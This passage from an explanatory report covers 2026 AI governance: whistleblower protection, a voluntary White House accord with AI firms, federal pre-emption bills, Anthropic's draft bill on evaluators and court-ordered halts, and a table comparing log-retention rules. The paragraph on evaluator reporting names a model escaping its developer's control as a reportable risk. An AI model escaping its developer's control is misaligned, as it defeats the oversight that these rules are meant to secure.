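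The dismissals at OpenAI show another gap. Tomek Korbak warned internally about monitoring, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed him for this. His warnings could qualify for protection if California law covered his employment and he reasonably believed there was a substantial danger. His conversations with METR would be harder to protect because the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

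### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that gave its auditor incomplete logs would risk little more than embarrassment.

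Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Several proposals would create one that overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Democratic leaders in the House rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

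*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law that addressed catastrophic risks. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. It would therefore override Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit took place.

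In return, evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator directly if the fee didn't depend on the findings. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the draft handled evaluators' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act and noted that evaluators would be employed on a continuing basis. Continuing employment would improve their chance of catching someone who disables a rule for one night.

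But the evaluator would have to alert the Commerce Department only if it found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. A secret exemption for one customer would rarely meet that test, so the evaluator might report it only to the company.

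Most of the public criticism concerned the power to stop a dangerous model. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order, from a single federal court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argued that state attorneys general should also be able to apply, so that a reckless developer couldn't continue just because one official failed to act.

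The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic defended the bill as a way for the federal government to "block or deter dangerous deployments", with mandatory testing, public reports and independent evaluation. There is also a case for limiting the government's discretion. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and both Bullock and Wiblin accept that officials could abuse a broad shutdown power. That is a reason to give the courts a role, but a much weaker reason to remove the states' audits and incident reports.

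After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the pre-emption clauses. According to Wiblin, states would be able to set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but he saw no sign that the states could halt a model themselves. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the bill as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals.

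### The requirements side by side

| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Protected against whom | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems: automatic event logs | At least six months | No explicit protection against the company's own staff | Competent authorities, including the AI Office |
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f) | Broker-dealers: business records | Three or six years for most records | Anyone, including staff, through write-once storage or a trail of every change | Securities regulators |
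| NIST's catalogue | US federal agencies, and others by contract or choice: audit records | A period the organisation sets | Unauthorised users; at higher levels, most privileged users too | People the organisation authorises |
| California SB 53 | Large developers: full versions of redacted documents, but no audit log of rule changes | Five years | Insiders and outsiders, for unreleased weights only | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries |
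| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers: a safety framework, but no audit log of rule changes | No period for audit logs | No rule on altering logs | The state receives incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large developers: unredacted audit reports | While they deploy a frontier model, plus five years | No known rule on altering logs | An independent auditor, for materials "reasonably necessary" |
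| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily: internal controls | No enforceable period | No enforceable protection | An external auditor |
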